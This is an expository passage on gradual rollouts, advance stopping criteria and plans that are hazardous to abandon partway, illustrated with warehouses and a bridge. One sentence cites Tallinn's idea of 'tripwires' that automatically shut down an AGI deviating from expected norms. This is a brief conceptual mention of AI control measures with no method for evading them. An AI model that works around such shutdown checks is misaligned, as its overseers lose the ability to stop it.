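How well a gradual rollout limits the damage from a flawed plan depends on how soon the flaw becomes visible. Suppose a company reorganizes 20 warehouses, one a month. A flaw that shows up within a month affects one warehouse. If it takes six months to show up, it affects about six, and if it takes two years, the company will have finished before anyone notices. Converting all the warehouses at once would have taken a month or two, so the gradual rollout also means a year and a half of slower deliveries.

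Someone also has to decide in advance what would justify stopping. In his 2011 phone call with Karnofsky, Tallinn mentioned "tripwires", automatic mechanisms that would shut down an AGI if its behavior departed from expected norms. A company could likewise set limits for a plan, for example halting it if errors rise by a tenth or if staff can no longer run a converted warehouse for a week without the planner. Managers can set these limits without understanding why the plan works. The limits won't catch harms that nobody measures, and Armstrong pointed out that people may not want to stop a harmful plan that seems to be going well.

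Some plans are also dangerous to abandon partway. A town that stops halfway through building its stone bridge has a closed road and no bridge. Designers can ask for plans that leave something usable after every stage, such as converting one warehouse at a time. This would exclude plans that are useful only once complete, such as moving a company's records to a new system that can't run alongside the old one.
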